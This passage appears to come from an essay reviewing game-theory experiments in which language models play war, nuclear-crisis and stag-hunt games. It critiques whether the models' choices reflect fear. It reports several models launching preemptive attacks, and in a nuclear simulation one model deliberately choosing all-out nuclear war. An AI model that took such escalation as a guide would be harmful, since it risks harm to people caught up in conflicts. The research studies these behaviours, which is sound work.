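Adding a third agent made war more common, which fits the theory that peace is more fragile in larger groups. When the agents knew when the game would end, war always broke out, and 60 of those 80 wars began in the first period. In their written reasoning, the agents often worked back from the last period, when none of them would have a future to protect.

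Some of the reasoning was openly preemptive. In one game, GPT-5 justified its attack as the "maximin, risk-dominant choice", since attacking avoided the worst outcome. Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the written reasons as precautionary or preemptive in the two-agent version and 34 per cent in the three-agent version, but warns that such text does not directly show a model's mental state.

However, the game gives agents a reason to attack out of greed as well as fear. The instructions ranked attacking a peaceful opponent above mutual restraint, so an agent that cared only about the current period would attack even if it was certain its opponent would not. A version that ranked mutual restraint first would isolate fear better. Results also differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet started no wars in the basic two-agent version, while GPT-5 games ended in war 96 per cent of the time across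 all four versions.

Allowing messages cut the number of joint attacks by about three-quarters but left the number of one-sided attacks about the same. Of the 34 wars with messages, 33 began in the first period, when agents sent their first messages and made their first choices at the same time, so no agent could have read a reassuring message before choosing. The prospect of talking later, or the different wording of the instructions, must explain most of the drop. The results therefore don't show that reassurance reduced attacks made out of fear but not attacks made for gain.

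*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a much richer setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen knew this was an accident.

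Threats rarely made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and actual use, and after 18 per cent of actions at the level of tactical nuclear use. De-escalation meant only reducing violence. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, although in theory a side that fears attack may not need to strike first if it can concede.

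One of Payne's seven scenarios, "First Strike Fear", was about the danger of a surprise attack. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war against GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war against Gemini, but only because an accident turned the final nuclear warning it had chosen into an attack. In the same scenario, Claude wrote during a game against Gemini that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated.

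These results show that some models will escalate under the threat of a first strike, but they don't show that fear was the reason. Every game produced a winner, so lasting peace had little value of its own, and a side could gain by attacking an opponent that meant no harm. The scenario also set a deadline, and behaviour was very different in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing in open-ended games to strategic nuclear threats in games with a deadline, though Payne notes that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Each scenario had only a few games, and the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released may behave differently.

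Simpler stag hunts would allow a cleaner test, and several recent papers use them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two, one with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for V, F, W and S, and a riskier one with 5, 4, 3 and 0. Their tipping points are 33 and 25 per cent, so the safe choice is risk-dominant in both. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four models each broadcast one word before choosing. Each gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, and a model that hunts a hare always gets 3. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses ten agents, each of which gets 20 if all ten hunt the stag and 12 for hunting a hare.

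The earlier rule for groups predicts that the hunt will fail in both larger games. With four players, a hunter at the cutoff believes the hunt has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, so the stag is worth 2.5 on average, against 3 for the safe choice. With ten players, the chance is one in ten, and the stag is worth 2 against 12. But the rule assumes that players have private estimates of the payoffs, and the instructions in these two games give every player the exact payoffs. Models that hunted the stag together would therefore not contradict the theory.

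Experimenters also need to be careful about what the models see of each other's actions. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies coordination when communication is corrupted, and distinguishes between what the agents chose, what later agents saw, and the result that each record implies. Without these distinctions, an experimenter who corrupts the record of a peaceful choice might mistake the corruption itself for a breakdown of trust.

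The test with private estimates suggested earlier for human players would also suit language models, and experimenters could change only the payoff from being attacked by surprise. If the models attacked more often when that payoff fell, even though the payoff from launching a surprise attack had not changed, fear would be the most likely explanation. Experimenters could also tell two copies of one model that they had received the same estimate, and see whether the attacks stopped.
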